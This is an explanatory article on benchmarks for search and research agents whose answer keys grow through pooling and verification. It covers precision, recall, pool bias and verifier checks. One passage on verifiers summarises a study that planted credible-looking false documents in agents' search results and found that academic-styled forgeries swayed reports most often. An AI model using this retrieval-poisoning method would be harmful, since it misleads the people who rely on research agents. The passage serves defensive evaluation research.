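# Benchmarks for language-model agents whose answer keys grow with verified new answers

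## Answer keys and the correct answers they miss

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring how well a system does them, so that researchers can compare systems. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in a loop, searching the web, opening files or running programs until they have an answer to submit. The answer may be one word, a table of forty names or a page of conclusions. The scorer compares it with the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, also called the reference answers or the ground truth. If the answer is a longer text, the scorer usually first splits it into claims, which are single checkable statements such as a named item or a reported finding.

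Three numbers summarise the comparison. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a Google benchmark for web-search agents, write them in terms of two sets, the answers given (S) and the answers on the key (G):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

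Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are on the key, and recall is the share of the key's answers that the agent gave. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent gains little by submitting many guesses or only one safe answer.

Suppose a question asks for every bridge in a city built before 1900, and the key lists eight. An agent names ten bridges, and six of them are on the key. Its precision is 6/10 = 0.60, its recall is 6/8 = 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. The other four are unlisted answers, meaning that they match nothing on the key, whether they are right or wrong. A historian then finds that two of the four do date from before 1900. Once those two are added, the key has ten entries and the agent has found eight, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. The agent's answer hasn't changed, so the lower score partly reflected what the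 key's compiler had missed.

Even the new recall is provisional, because it depends on how many correct answers exist in the whole city, and the historian checked only four bridges. Correcting precision requires checking only the answers the agent gave.

### Why the number of correct answers is often unknown

The number of correct answers is sometimes easy to establish. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) moved questions from four existing datasets onto a fixed collection of 553 million web documents and rechecked the answers. They could call a set of answers complete if a document gave the full list or its size, or if the question fixed a domain whose members they could check one by one. Otherwise, their agents searched list documents, known candidates and category descriptions until no plausible candidate remained unresolved. The researchers describe this as a best-effort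 judgment, since proof would have required checking every document in the collection.

Showing that every answer on a key is correct is much easier than showing that the key includes every correct answer. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use external software tools, the key lists alternative tools that would achieve the required effect. An audit confirmed that the listed alternatives work but did not test whether the list was complete.

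Answer keys for other open-ended tasks are even less complete than those for lists. A dataset supports an indefinite number of true statements, but a key built from a published analysis contains only the few that the analysts chose to report. Similarly, a key for finding defects in a program contains only the defects someone has already noticed.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to score agents against an answer key of published findings. It takes 30 studies of how language models behave and gives agents each study's research question, but withholds the experimental design and conclusion. The agent has to plan the experiments, run them and write up what it found. One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where in a long input the relevant passage sits. The published answer is a U-shape, with accuracy highest when the passage is at the start or the end.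 For scoring, a language model splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's reported result into claims. An agent's claim is a true positive if at least one of the paper's claims entails it. Every other claim counts as a false positive, without any check of whether it is true.

Under this rule the best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 (most runs date from August 2025), averaged 52.1% precision, 48.3% recall and an F1 of 46.7. Because some of the false positives might be valid findings, Wang and colleagues sorted them. Depending on the agent, between 76% and 95% of the false positives either contradicted the published finding or had nothing to do with the question. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were "alternative" conclusions, which are plausible but not supported by the original results. These made up about five in every hundred of Claude Code's claims, so even if all of them were true, its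 precision would rise by only about five points. This suggests that a fixed key distorts scores only modestly when the question is narrow and the key comes from a careful study.

But the sorting treated the published finding as correct, so a true result that disagreed with it would be classed as "contradictory", the largest group for three of the four agents. One task is to determine whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The published study found that it does. One agent, whose write-up appears in the paper's appendix, reported that it had removed racial cues from 100 patients' notes, added back one racial label at a time and found no significant difference. Wang and colleagues blame failures on this task on agents that left demographic cues in the notes, but this agent reported removing them. It also had usable replies for only 182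 of its 500 prompts, so its null result may well reflect too little data. Someone would have to examine the experiment to find out, because the answer key can't settle it.

### The earlier evidence from question answering

Researchers met the same problem years before agents, in open-domain question answering, where a system answers short factual questions without being told where to look. Natural Questions, a standard dataset, paired real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Scorers counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference string after minor clean-up.

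A 2020 competition called EfficientQA used questions of this kind, with up to five reference answers each. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) reported in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that these answers were "often not exhaustive", so the organisers had three people rate each of the leading systems' predictions. Most systems' accuracy rose by a relative 17 to 25 percent, counting only answers that at least two raters called definitely correct. The ratings also reversed close rankings. For example, Microsoft's system led Facebook's by 54.00% to 53.89% on string matching, but Facebook's led by 67.38% to 65.80% on human ratings.

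The gap widened once large language models began to answer in full sentences. For *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from the same dataset, which gave 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair without knowing which system had produced it, using a search engine when they needed evidence, and a third settled the 202 disagreements. They then added the accepted answers to the key and scored all 12 systems again. The score of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 12.6% to 71.4% without worked examples in its prompt. With examples, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8%, which moved InstructGPT into first place ahead of the previous leader, EMDR², whose score rose from 53.2% to 73.1%. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports a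 similar change in ranking among five other systems. GPT-4 scored 61.8% by string matching and 80.3% by human judgment, which moved it ahead of Bing's chatbot.

These jumps overstate how much was missing from the keys. Of the 493 correct answers that string matching rejected, Kamalloo and colleagues attributed 50.3% to different wording of the same answer and 15.0% to a different level of detail, such as a year where the key had a full date. Most current benchmarks use a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which removes much of this problem. When GPT-4 judged the answers in this study, the number of correct answers rejected fell from 493 to 137.

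List-style questions made up 20.6% of the misses, and the automated judges did much worse on them, accepting at most about half of the answers. One question asked for the strict nature reserves of the Philippines, and its key listed six places, far short of the full list. A judge that only compares answers with the key has no grounds for crediting a seventh. But a judge that relies on its own knowledge can accept unsupported answers. An automated judge built on InstructGPT accepted 30 of 47 long InstructGPT answers that the human judges had rejected for containing unsupported statements.

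Answer keys still miss correct answers. BrowseComp is a widely used benchmark whose questions are each supposed to have one short, hard-to-find answer. *Bathys* (2026), a paper on search agents, reviews BrowseComp's answer key and reports misspelled answers, as well as one question whose reference answer is Rishi Kapoor but which Matthew Avery Modine also fits. The researchers counted both names as correct, so their scores are based on a slightly different key from the official one.

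### What "dynamic" can mean

A growing key is an answer key to which people add new answers after checking them. Kamalloo and colleagues in effect did one round of this. Researchers often call a benchmark that changes over time "dynamic" or "living", but they usually don't mean that it has a growing key.

Benchmarks called "dynamic" or "living" most often add new questions. Test questions leak into training data, and a model can then score well from memory. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) treats dynamic benchmarks as a response to this. The effect of leakage can be large. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without web access, answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, an older benchmark of time-sensitive facts, but only 20.5% of a set freshly written from the news. The plan in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) is to discard,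 once a year, the questions that most leading models can answer without the web, and to generate replacements from newer material. *FIRE-Bench*, also labeled a "living benchmark", adds new tasks but leaves the answer keys for existing tasks unchanged.

Answers can also change because the world does. For example, the winner of the latest season of a television contest changes each year. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) draws its questions from live streams of edits so that they reflect recent changes. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental data, uses "dynamic ground truth" in a different sense, to mean answers computed from data.

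A growing key instead changes when its compiler learns of answers that were already correct, as the two extra bridges were when the list was compiled. In the benchmarks they audited, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found both answers that had gone stale and answer sets that had been incomplete from the start.

Adding a missing answer also differs from correcting a wrong one, though a maintained key needs both. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a correction to a benchmark of tax calculations. The program that generated the key left out an instruction that one line of the form could not fall below zero, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Each question still had only one right answer, so the 27 new answers replaced the old ones. Expert labels can also be unreliable. *DeepFact* (2026) argues that a single round of them makes a fragile key for checking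 long research reports.

### Asking only questions with a complete answer

A benchmark's designers can avoid much of this by choosing questions whose answers form a closed, complete set. Gupta and colleagues did so for the 900 prompts of *DeepSearchQA*, tying each question to a date or a static source, such as "World Bank data from 2023". Three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. The team resolved any discrepancy by correcting the key, overruling the reviewer or discarding the question as ambiguous.

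If the key is complete, the fixed rule is fair, because any extra answer is wrong, such as Pluto in a list of the planets. The researchers separately report how often an agent gave every answer on the key plus at least one extra, which they interpret as hedging. The top agent, Gemini Deep Research, did this on 10.3% of prompts.

That reading depends on the keys being as complete as they look. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept 71 *DeepSearchQA* questions and changed the answers to six of them. Some revisions in the project made up for evidence missing from the document collection, so the six changes don't give an error rate for the original keys. But GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the right set on 90.1% of those 71 questions, and even two or three faulty keys would account for a large share of its seven failures.

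*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) automated the closed design for Korean. Each of its 228 tasks requires a table of every member of a bounded set, such as the teams in a league or the winners of an election, with several facts about each member. One agent builds the table, and a second lists the members again from the question alone. The table passes if the two lists agree closely enough. Facts that might change carry an "as-of" date, and a column is removed if a second look-up gives different values. Jeong calls the agreement a proxy for completeness, which seems right, since two agents searching the same web can overlook the same obscure member.

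Requiring a closed set of answers limits the questions a benchmark can ask. Gupta and colleagues motivate their benchmark with requests such as listing every semiconductor company with a price-earnings ratio under 20 and "a presence in Southeast Asia", but what counts as a presence is debatable, and their actual prompts are much more tightly specified. They leave lists that change over time to future work. Questions about what a dataset shows, or what is wrong with a program, rarely have a closed set of answers. Even among questions that do, the need for a checkable list skews the choice of subject. In the hardest tier of *Ko-WideSearch*, 30 of the 45 tables cover sports seasons, because those were the grids Jeong's pipeline could build most reliably.

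## Collecting new answers from the systems being tested

When a question has no closed set of answers, the tested systems' own answers are an obvious place to look for missing ones. Pooling means collecting the answers of several systems and judging the combined set. Suppose three agents answer the question about bridges built before 1900 and give 30 names in total. A researcher merges the three lists and removes duplicates, including a bridge that goes by two names, which leaves 17 bridges. The historian checks all 17 and finds that 11 qualify. The new key consists of those 11 plus any bridge on the original key that no agent named, and the researcher scores all three agents against it.

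This takes much less work than examining every bridge in the city, and each of the three agents gets credit for its correct discoveries. But nobody has checked the bridges that no agent named. If a fourth agent names one of them next year, that answer counts as wrong unless someone revises the answer key.

Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975 for testing document search, and TREC, a series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, made it popular. Nobody could read a whole collection for each query, so TREC's assessors read the documents that the competing systems ranked highest, and scorers treated the rest as irrelevant. TREC's question-answering evaluations later included list questions, which asked for every instance of something. The final answer list for such a question included both the answers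 the assessors had found and correct ones the systems returned. In effect, the answer key grew once, between submission and scoring.

### How much a pool adds

*SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail what pooling added to one answer key. The task is to take a statement from medicine or biology, such as "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors", and find every research abstract that supports or refutes it. Each correct answer pairs a statement with an abstract that has evidence about it. An earlier version of the test had about 5,000 abstracts, and its key held 209 such pairs for the 279 statements that the researchers reused. They enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts, so the old key was bound to be missing many correct pairs.

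The researchers pooled the output of four existing systems. A shared search step retrieved 50 abstracts for each statement, and each system scored its confidence that each abstract contained evidence about the statement. The researchers then took each system's 250 highest-scoring pairs of statement and abstract, ranked across all the statements at once. TREC usually judges a fixed number of documents per query instead, so a query with little to find gets as much judging effort as one with a lot. The systems' selections overlapped, so the 1,000 selected pairs included 732 different ones.

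Three annotators with degrees in biology-related fields judged the pairs. The first annotator rejected pairs that clearly had no evidence. If a pair might have some evidence, a second annotator checked the label and the two discussed any disagreement. This procedure guards against adding wrong answers to the key but does less to catch good evidence that the first annotator dismissed. The annotators accepted 251 pairs, which raised the key from 209 pairs to 460.

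| Pair found by | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 154 | 374 | 29% |
| Two systems | 71 | 79 | 47% |
| Three systems | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| All four systems | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Pairs that two systems found were right more often than pairs that only one found, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. But it would have been a poor rule for admitting pairs without human judgment. Admitting every pair that at least two systems found would have missed 154 of the 251 new pairs (61%), and more than half of the 204 pairs admitted would have been wrong.

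The judging also took some thought, because in 91 of the 206 pairs that the annotators examined for this, the evidence didn't quite match the statement. For example, one statement was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract reported better survival only for women with gynaecological cancers. Of the 81 statements with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had evidence both for and against them. Half of the 460 pairs belonged to just 34 statements, mostly short ones about well-studied subjects.

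Wadden and colleagues estimated how much evidence the pool missed in several ways, partly following a 1998 paper by Justin Zobel on the reliability of large search experiments. Their procedure would have shown annotators 171 of the 209 original pairs, or 82%. That figure is probably optimistic for the new abstracts, since researchers had developed the four systems on the original collection. The top 50 pairs from each system yielded 83 new pieces of evidence, while going from the top 200 to the top 250 yielded only 24. Adding the last 25 pairs from each system changed every F1 score by less than 2%, but adding the fourth system changed the F1 of two systems by 10%. Running other systems would therefore probably have found more of the missing evidence than judging more pairs from these four.

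### LiveDRBench

Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, applied pooling to "deep research" systems, agents that search the web at length before writing a report. Their benchmark, LiveDRBench, is a Microsoft project with 100 tasks. It scores the claims in a system's answer and ignores the quality of the prose.

Many of the tasks reverse existing problems. In the CURIE dataset, for example, a model must list the properties reported in a materials-science paper, whereas in LiveDRBench it receives the properties and must identify the material and the paper. One task supplies a band gap of 3.35 eV, a binding energy of 60 meV and some crystal dimensions. The researchers made the seven aviation tasks the same way, starting from official accident reports and asking the system to identify the incident from a description.

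An inverted problem always has at least one correct answer, the document it started from, but it may have others. For example, the crystal measurements above fit zinc oxide, which many papers describe. The researchers therefore checked each task by hand. If they found other correct answers, they either added properties to the question until only one answer remained or added the other answers to the key.

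Other tasks were open-ended from the start. Twenty call for complete lists, such as every Oscar-winning film released from 2005 to 2011 that adapts a work by a woman. Scripts scraped a first version of their answer keys from the web, and each question required sifting 80 to 140 candidates to find 8 to 30 answers. Another 17 tasks present an invented research abstract that blends ideas from recent machine-learning papers, and the system has to find the papers that already contain those ideas. The key for these tasks started with papers that peer reviewers had named in public discussions, and the researchers added others they noticed themselves. Probably no one could be sure that such a key was complete.

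Each claim can have subclaims, which are details that support it. In the materials tasks the claim is the name of the material and the subclaim is the title of the source paper. If a system gives *n* claims and the key has *m*, the scores are (leaving out an optional weight for important claims):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,p_i \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,r_i$$

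Here *s* is normally 1 if the claim matches one on the key and 0 if it doesn't. The factors *p* and *r* are the precision and recall of the claim's subclaims, and both equal 1 if the claim has no subclaims. A claim therefore scores zero if it is wrong or if all its subclaims are wrong.

Suppose the key has five claims with two subclaims each. An agent gives three claims, all correct, and gets both subclaims right for the first, one for the second and none for the third. The claims score 1, 0.5 and 0, so precision is 1.5/3 = 0.50 and recall is 1.5/5 = 0.30. Without the subclaims, precision would have been 1.00 and recall 0.60.

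Java and colleagues adopted the rule so that a system couldn't score well by remembering an answer it had never found a source for. The effect was large on the materials tasks, where OpenAI's system had an F1 of 0.735 for naming the right paper and 0.504 for naming the right material, but only 0.314 for the two together. The rule also makes more work for whoever maintains the key, because the list of acceptable sources can be incomplete too. An agent that names the right material and cites a valid paper scores zero if that paper isn't in the key.

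The researchers acknowledged that a fixed key would count some correct claims as wrong. They collected the output of the systems under test, reviewed every claim by hand, and added any correct ones that were missing from the key. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each system automatically by comparing its claims with the enlarged key, which is included in the published benchmark.

Neither the paper nor the documentation of its code repository, Microsoft's *LiveDRBench*, reports how many answers the review added. The paper also gives no scores from before the additions, so readers can't estimate how much the answer key grew. It is also unclear which systems' answers were added. The review covered "all DR systems under evaluation", which certainly includes the deep research products of OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The paper also tested six ordinary models with web search as baselines,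 but it doesn't say whether the researchers reviewed those models' claims on every task.

In these first results, from August 2025, OpenAI's system had an average precision of 0.629, recall of 0.519 and F1 of 0.550. Perplexity's F1 was 0.331 and Google Gemini's was 0.236. Scores on single categories ranged from 0.02, for Gemini on materials, to 0.72, for OpenAI on finding papers that use a given set of geographic datasets. The version that Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) presented at a conference added an open-source agent called DeepResearcher, and OpenAI's 0.55 was still the top score. All of these systems are now well behind the leading ones.

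The researchers also repeated the scoring with their own judgments in place of GPT-4o's. The unweighted averages were nearly the same, at 0.556, 0.361 and 0.261 by hand and 0.555, 0.355 and 0.263 with GPT-4o. This shows that GPT-4o matches answers to the key about as well as people do, but it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the benchmark can "reliably evaluate any new model" with the automated scorer. The people used the same key, which had grown only from systems already tested. If a new agent finds a correct answer that those systems all missed, that answer will be missing from the key whether GPT-4o or a person does the matching. Microsoft's planned updates to the benchmark are new tasks, which wouldn't help with this.

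### Systems outside the pool

Pool bias favors the systems whose answers are collected for judging. If these systems give correct answers that are missing from the key, those answers are added to it. When any other system gives a correct answer that is missing from the key, the answer is counted as wrong, which lowers the system's precision, and the system gets no credit for it in recall.

Researchers usually estimate the size of the effect with a leave-one-out test. They take a system that was in the pool, remove from the key the answers that only this system contributed, and score it again. The drop in its score is roughly what it would have lost if it had not been in the pool. Wadden and colleagues did this for their four systems. They also scored a fifth, ARSJoint, which became available only after the annotation had finished.

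| System | F1 with its own answers pooled | F1 with them left out |
|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 36.4 | 30.5 |
| ParagraphJoint | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| MultiVerS | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| MultiVerS, trained with fewer irrelevant examples | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| ARSJoint | not in the pool | 41.4 |

Three of the four systems lost about 15% of their score. On the original small collection, ARSJoint had slightly outscored ParagraphJoint, by 71.2 to 69.1. On the large one, it appears to be nine points behind, at 41.4 against 50.3. But if ParagraphJoint is also scored as if its answers had not been collected for judging, it gets 42.3, and the gap shrinks to less than a point. Nearly all of ARSJoint's apparent weakness arose because nobody had judged its answers.

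MultiVerS lost only 1.5% because it was closely fitted to the original collection and found little evidence among the new abstracts, so it had few discoveries to lose. Pool bias most affects systems that find things others don't, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to reward discovery. It can also change how systems compare. With all four in the pool, MultiVerS and the two systems just behind it are within about two points of each other. With each left out in turn, MultiVerS leads by eight points.

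Wadden and colleagues recommend comparing any new system with the left-out scores. This requires no extra work and puts all systems at the same disadvantage, but it gives none of them credit for new discoveries. Judging the new system's answers and adding them to the key gives that credit, but the older systems must then be scored again. Another option is to use statistical corrections, which need only a sample of the unjudged answers.

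The leave-one-out test can only reveal answers that one pooled system found and the others missed, so it can't detect answers that all of them missed. In this experiment, all four systems shared a search step and so chose from the same 50 abstracts per statement. A new system with a different search method might find evidence outside those abstracts, and could lose more than 15%. The same would apply to a pool of agents that all rely on one search engine. For LiveDRBench, Java and colleagues report no leave-one-out test.

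### Recall against a union

Some benchmarks start with no answer key and build one entirely from the correct answers of the systems being tested. Parallel, a company that sells web search to AI developers, tested its product FindAll this way in November 2025. FindAll takes a description and returns a list of matching companies, people or places. Parallel wrote 40 questions for the test, including one that asked for every wedding venue in Florida with room for 150 to 300 guests, indoor and outdoor options, in-house catering and free dates in 2025. Nobody has a complete list of such venues. According to Parallel's *FindAll API* page, the key combined all the correct matches that the compared products returned.

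By this measure, the most expensive version of FindAll had a recall of 61.3%, the middle version 52.5% and the cheapest 30.3%. OpenAI's Deep Research had 21% (19.5% in a chart on the same page), the search company Exa 19.2% and Anthropic's research product 15.3%. Parallel didn't publish precision figures or explain how it decided which matches were correct.

The 61.3% is a share of what the compared products found between them, so it is relative recall. The share of all existing venues is lower by an unknown amount, unless the products together found them all. Suppose product A finds 50 correct items and product B finds 80, with 30 in common. Together they find 100, so their relative recall is 50% and 80%. If 200 correct items exist, their true recall is 25% and 40%. The ratio between the two products' recall is the same in both cases because they share a denominator, which is the standard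 defence of relative recall.

The defence doesn't apply to F1. Suppose A gave 55 answers and B gave 160, so that A's precision is 91% and B's is 50%. A then has the higher F1 when scored against the union (0.65 to 0.62), but B has the higher F1 when scored against the true total of 200 (0.44 to 0.39). A union key overstates every system's recall, which favours the more cautious system in F1.

A product's relative recall also depends on which other products are tested with it. NewsCatcher, which sells a rival to FindAll called CatchAll, has run several tests of this kind on news events, such as all the product recalls announced in one week. NewsCatcher's *how we evaluated catchall against competitors* describes the first test and explains how it removed duplicates, first within each product's results and then across products. A missed duplicate puts the same event on the key twice, which distorts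 the recall scores. A first attempt, which clustered similar texts, was only 60–70% accurate, so NewsCatcher grouped records by keyword and had a language model compare them within each group. NewsCatcher acknowledges that the result is "observable recall", limited to events that at least one product found.

NewsCatcher's *web search api benchmark q1 2026* (2026) describes the second test, which had two pools for the same 32 queries, one for the products' more thorough modes and one for their cheaper modes. The thorough pool contained 6,025 different events and the cheap pool 860. Parallel's thorough mode found 334 events, or 5.5% of its pool, and its cheap mode found 263, or 30.6% of its pool. NewsCatcher warns against comparing recall between the two pools, but then compares F1, which depends on recall. It reports that Parallel's cheap mode beat the thorough one by 0.406 to 0.103 and that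 it has no explanation. The thorough mode scored lower because its answer key was seven times as long, even though it found more events and had higher precision, at 78% against 60%.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. NewsCatcher reports that Exa's recall in these tests rose from 19.6% in March 2026 to 41.6% in September. But Exa found about the same number of events per query, 37 in March and 35 in September, while the pool shrank from 188 events per query to 84. The queries had also changed, so the two percentages are very weak evidence of whether Exa's product had improved.

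Each vendor's product came first in its own test. The middle version of FindAll found far more than Exa in Parallel's test (52.5% against 19.2%) but far less in NewsCatcher's March test (5.5% against 19.6%). The subject may explain part of the difference, since Parallel mostly asked about companies and people and NewsCatcher about news events. In November 2026, Parallel (2026) wrote that FindAll had no current benchmark and cited NewsCatcher's March result as the only independent one it knew of. NewsCatcher is independent of Parallel and Exa, but it was testing its own product against theirs.

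NewsCatcher's figures are detailed enough for a rough leave-one-out test. In the thorough pool, CatchAll found 4,807 of the 6,025 events. Based on how many events each rival found that CatchAll missed, at most 563 of those 4,807 also appeared in a rival's results. So at least 4,244 events, about 70% of the answer key, are in it only because CatchAll returned them and NewsCatcher's process accepted them. If NewsCatcher had pooled only the other four products, those events would have counted as errors. CatchAll's precision would have fallen from 63% to about 7% at most, and Exa would have come first.

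Which ranking is more accurate depends on whether those 4,244 events are real and relevant. NewsCatcher used a language model to judge this, one whose labels had matched its staff's 92% of the time. When NewsCatcher couldn't fetch a rival's page, it counted the result as correct without checking it. Such results made up 40% to 70% of some rivals' correct answers in the first test, and still made up 16.8% of Parallel's in March.

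## Checking a new answer against the evidence given for it

NewsCatcher's ranking depended on whether its process had correctly accepted thousands of events that only its own product had found. Every growing answer key depends on decisions like these, and the person or model that makes them is called the verifier. Supporting evidence is whatever a system offers for a claim, such as a source, a passage, a test or a program run. Adding an unlisted answer to the key is called an admission, or a false admission if the answer is wrong.

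### Six checks on one answer

Suppose an agent answers the question about bridges built before 1900 with Mill Lane Bridge, gives the year as 1897, and cites a page on a local history society's website.

The verifier first checks whether the answer is already on the key under another name. The key lists an Old Mill Bridge, but a map shows that it is 400 metres from Mill Lane Bridge, so the two are separate answers.

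The next step is to check the answer against the conditions in the question. The structure has to be a bridge, stand inside the city and date from before 1900. Checking each condition separately is safer, because an answer that fits most of them can look right as a whole. For example, *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for products that search for people, includes a query for senior product managers at financial-technology startups in Singapore. One product returned a product manager at a traditional bank in Singapore. Mill Lane Bridge meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if the date is right.

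The verifier then checks that the cited source exists, and the society's page opens. A program can test this by requesting the address, but the result is weak evidence about the answer. An agent can find the right page and copy its address wrongly, as OpenAI's Operator did in one task of *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for web-search agents. A real source may also fail to support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which poses unsolved biomedical questions to agents, includes an audit of 3,342 citations that DeepSeek-V4 made to papers that exist. A judge model found that 41% supported the claim, 46% supported part of it and 13% did not support it. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

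The fourth check is whether the passage supports the claim. The society's page does, because it states that the present bridge at Mill Lane dates from 1897. Other pages might give only partial support or none. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of inadequate source: one on an unrelated subject, one on a related subject that never discusses the claim, and one that supports only part of the claim or a weaker version of it. A source can also be on the right subject and contradict the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. *CoVer* (2026), a method for checking claims against conflicting evidence, rejects a passage that only quotes a rumour or that concerns a different entity,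 time or scope, so it would reject a page about an earlier bridge at Mill Lane.

Programs can run the existence and support checks on a large scale. The pipeline in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) extracts each claim and its citation from a report, fetches the source and scores the pair. Leung and colleagues report that factual support in that study fell by about 42% as agents went from 2 to 150 tool calls.

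The fifth check is whether the source is reliable. The society's page is unsigned and cites no source for the date. The society's members probably know the area well, so the page is some evidence, but a careful verifier would want a second source.

Last, the verifier looks for a better source that contradicts the answer. The city engineer's register, compiled at the time, shows that the council approved the bridge in 1897 and opened it in 1903. The society apparently mistook the year of approval for the year of opening. The verifier rejects the answer, although the cited page exists and supports it.

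### Supported, true and undecidable

"Supported by the cited text" is a verdict on a claim and a passage, whereas "true" is a verdict on the claim and the world. Mill Lane Bridge is supported and false. An answer can also be true and unsupported, for instance if an agent finds a fact on one page and cites another. (LiveDRBench's subclaim rule would give such an answer no credit.)

Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell whether an answer is true or false. If the only record of a bridge's opening date had burned, nobody could say whether the bridge opened before 1900. An answer claiming that it did would be undecidable rather than false.

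Checking schemes often treat missing evidence and contradicting evidence as the same result. In *PeopleSearchBench*, "not met" covers both. Leung and colleagues told their judges to score a fact 0 whether a source contradicts it, omits it or leaves it unverifiable. *CoVer* labels a claim as refuted whenever it doesn't accept it. The maintainer of a growing key needs to distinguish the two cases, because they can set an undecidable answer aside in case better evidence turns up, but can discard one that a reliable record contradicts.

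Undecidable answers are probably common among research findings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that automate parts of research. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without the seeds or traces, a verifier can read how a system was meant to reach a result but may be unable to confirm that it did.

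### What a verifier misses by reading only the citation

A verifier that reads only the cited page uses little compute and is easy to rerun. It can check whether that page supports the answer, but it would have accepted Mill Lane Bridge.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents on 100 research tasks. For each task, they generated credible-looking documents that argued for a false conclusion and placed them among the search results available to the agents. Without these documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports did, across six combinations of agent software and model. Adding more documents had little further effect, with a peak of 61.0% at three.

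A document's appearance influenced the agents more than its supposed author did. Documents styled as academic papers persuaded them in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for social-media posts. The gap between high-authority and low-authority institutions was smaller (61.0% against 46.2%). The agents were writing reports rather than verifying single answers, but a verifier that sees only the cited document has no more information than they had. If it judged reliability by appearance, it would favour the most convincing forgeries.

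Searching further helps, though the study doesn't show by how much. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search all classed as misleading, so this agreement doesn't measure the models' accuracy. In one of the two agent systems, adding an agent that rechecked finished reports claim by claim cut adoption from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The extra agent searched the same collection as the original, including the planted documents, so it could find the false source again and accept it. A second search is most useful when it reaches sources independent of those in the first.

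Search also costs more than judging. The evaluation in *PeopleSearchBench* cost $150.04, including $89.40 for web searches to check answers and $12.60 for the model that judged the results. The searches cost about 75 cents per query, which covered the answers of all four products tested. Choosing a cheaper judge can also save money. Leung and colleagues compared eight judge models whose cost per decision differed by up to 49 times, and found that cost did not predict accuracy.

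### Benchmarks that check answers without a full key

*PeopleSearchBench* has 119 queries, most of which have no definite list of answers. A language model splits each query into conditions, 2.7 on average. For each person a product returns, the verifier searches the web on every condition and marks it as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The person's grade is the average of these marks, and anyone with at least 0.5 counts as "qualified". This threshold is reasonable for comparing products but too lenient for adding answers to a key. Someone who meets two conditions out of three gets 0.67 and qualifies, although the failed condition makes the answer wrong.

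Two reviewers tested the verifier by checking 200 person-query pairs with the same search tools. The verifier matched their consensus on 86.5% of its verdicts on individual conditions. The reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In 18 of the 26 disagreements, the verifier was stricter than the reviewers about "partly met", and in the other eight it found evidence they had missed.

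For the yes-or-no verdict on whether a person qualified, the paper reports 93.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. With two categories and that level of agreement, kappa cannot exceed about 0.86, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The team behind Lessie, one of the products tested, also wrote the benchmark, and Lessie came first with 65.2 points to 55.0 for Exa. The verifier did not know which product had returned which person, but a third of the score depends on how complete and usable a profile is, including its explanations of why the person matches.

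For a query about the co-founders of Anthropic, the verifier's searches returned conflicting information about some of them. The verifier marked the disputed claims "partly met". That label normally means that a person satisfies part of a condition, so it doesn't show that the sources disagreed.

*Mind2Web 2* handles answers that change from day to day, such as which furniture a shop has in stock within a budget. Each of its 130 tasks has a tree of checks rather than a list of correct items. The trees have 50 nodes on average and up to 603. The lowest nodes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an item's price is on the cited page. If a check marked as critical fails, the node directly above it scores zero. A language model extracts the statements and URLs from the agent's answer, then compares the statements with the text and a screenshot of each cited page.

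Someone who had not built these automated judges repeated 720 of their checks and disagreed with 35. That person and an experienced developer of the judges then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to the person's mistakes, three to the model and four to text hidden in collapsed sections of web pages. Counting the last two groups as judge errors gives the published accuracy of 99.03%.

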